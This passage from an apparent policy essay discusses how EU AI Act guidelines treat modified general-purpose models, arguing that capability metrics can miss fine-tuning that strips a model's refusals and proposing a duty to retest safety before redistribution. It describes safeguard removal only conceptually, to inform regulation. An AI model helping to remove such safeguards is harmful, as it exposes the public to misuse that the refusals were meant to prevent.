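where each C is the score on ability i. If d exceeds a limit set by policymakers, the modified model counts as new. But this could also miss the removal of refusals. A model that has stopped refusing may be no better at reasoning than before, so d could be close to zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risk, can change while its abilities stay the same. They suggest measuring tendencies as well but leave the method to future work.

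The guidelines treat training computation only as an indicator of whether a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly. Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission decides this case by case. The Commission could therefore treat someone who strips the safeguards from a very capable model as a provider, even after very little training.

Lowering the threshold for everyone would achieve much less. Below the level of systemic risk, a provider's duties concern documentation, copyright and data, so someone who removed a model's refusals would only have to describe how they did it. Universities and small firms would have more paperwork, and criminals would not comply.

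For models with systemic risk, the original developer is better placed to deal with small changes. The European Commission holds modifiers responsible for large changes because the original developer can't reasonably foresee them, which implies that the developer should foresee cheaper and more obvious ones. A practical way to do this is to fine-tune the model for malicious uses, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This doesn't address the case of a company that accidentally weakens a powerful model's safeguards and then publishes the result. A duty to repeat the safety tests before redistributing such a model would close this gap without affecting the many fine-tuners who work on smaller models.
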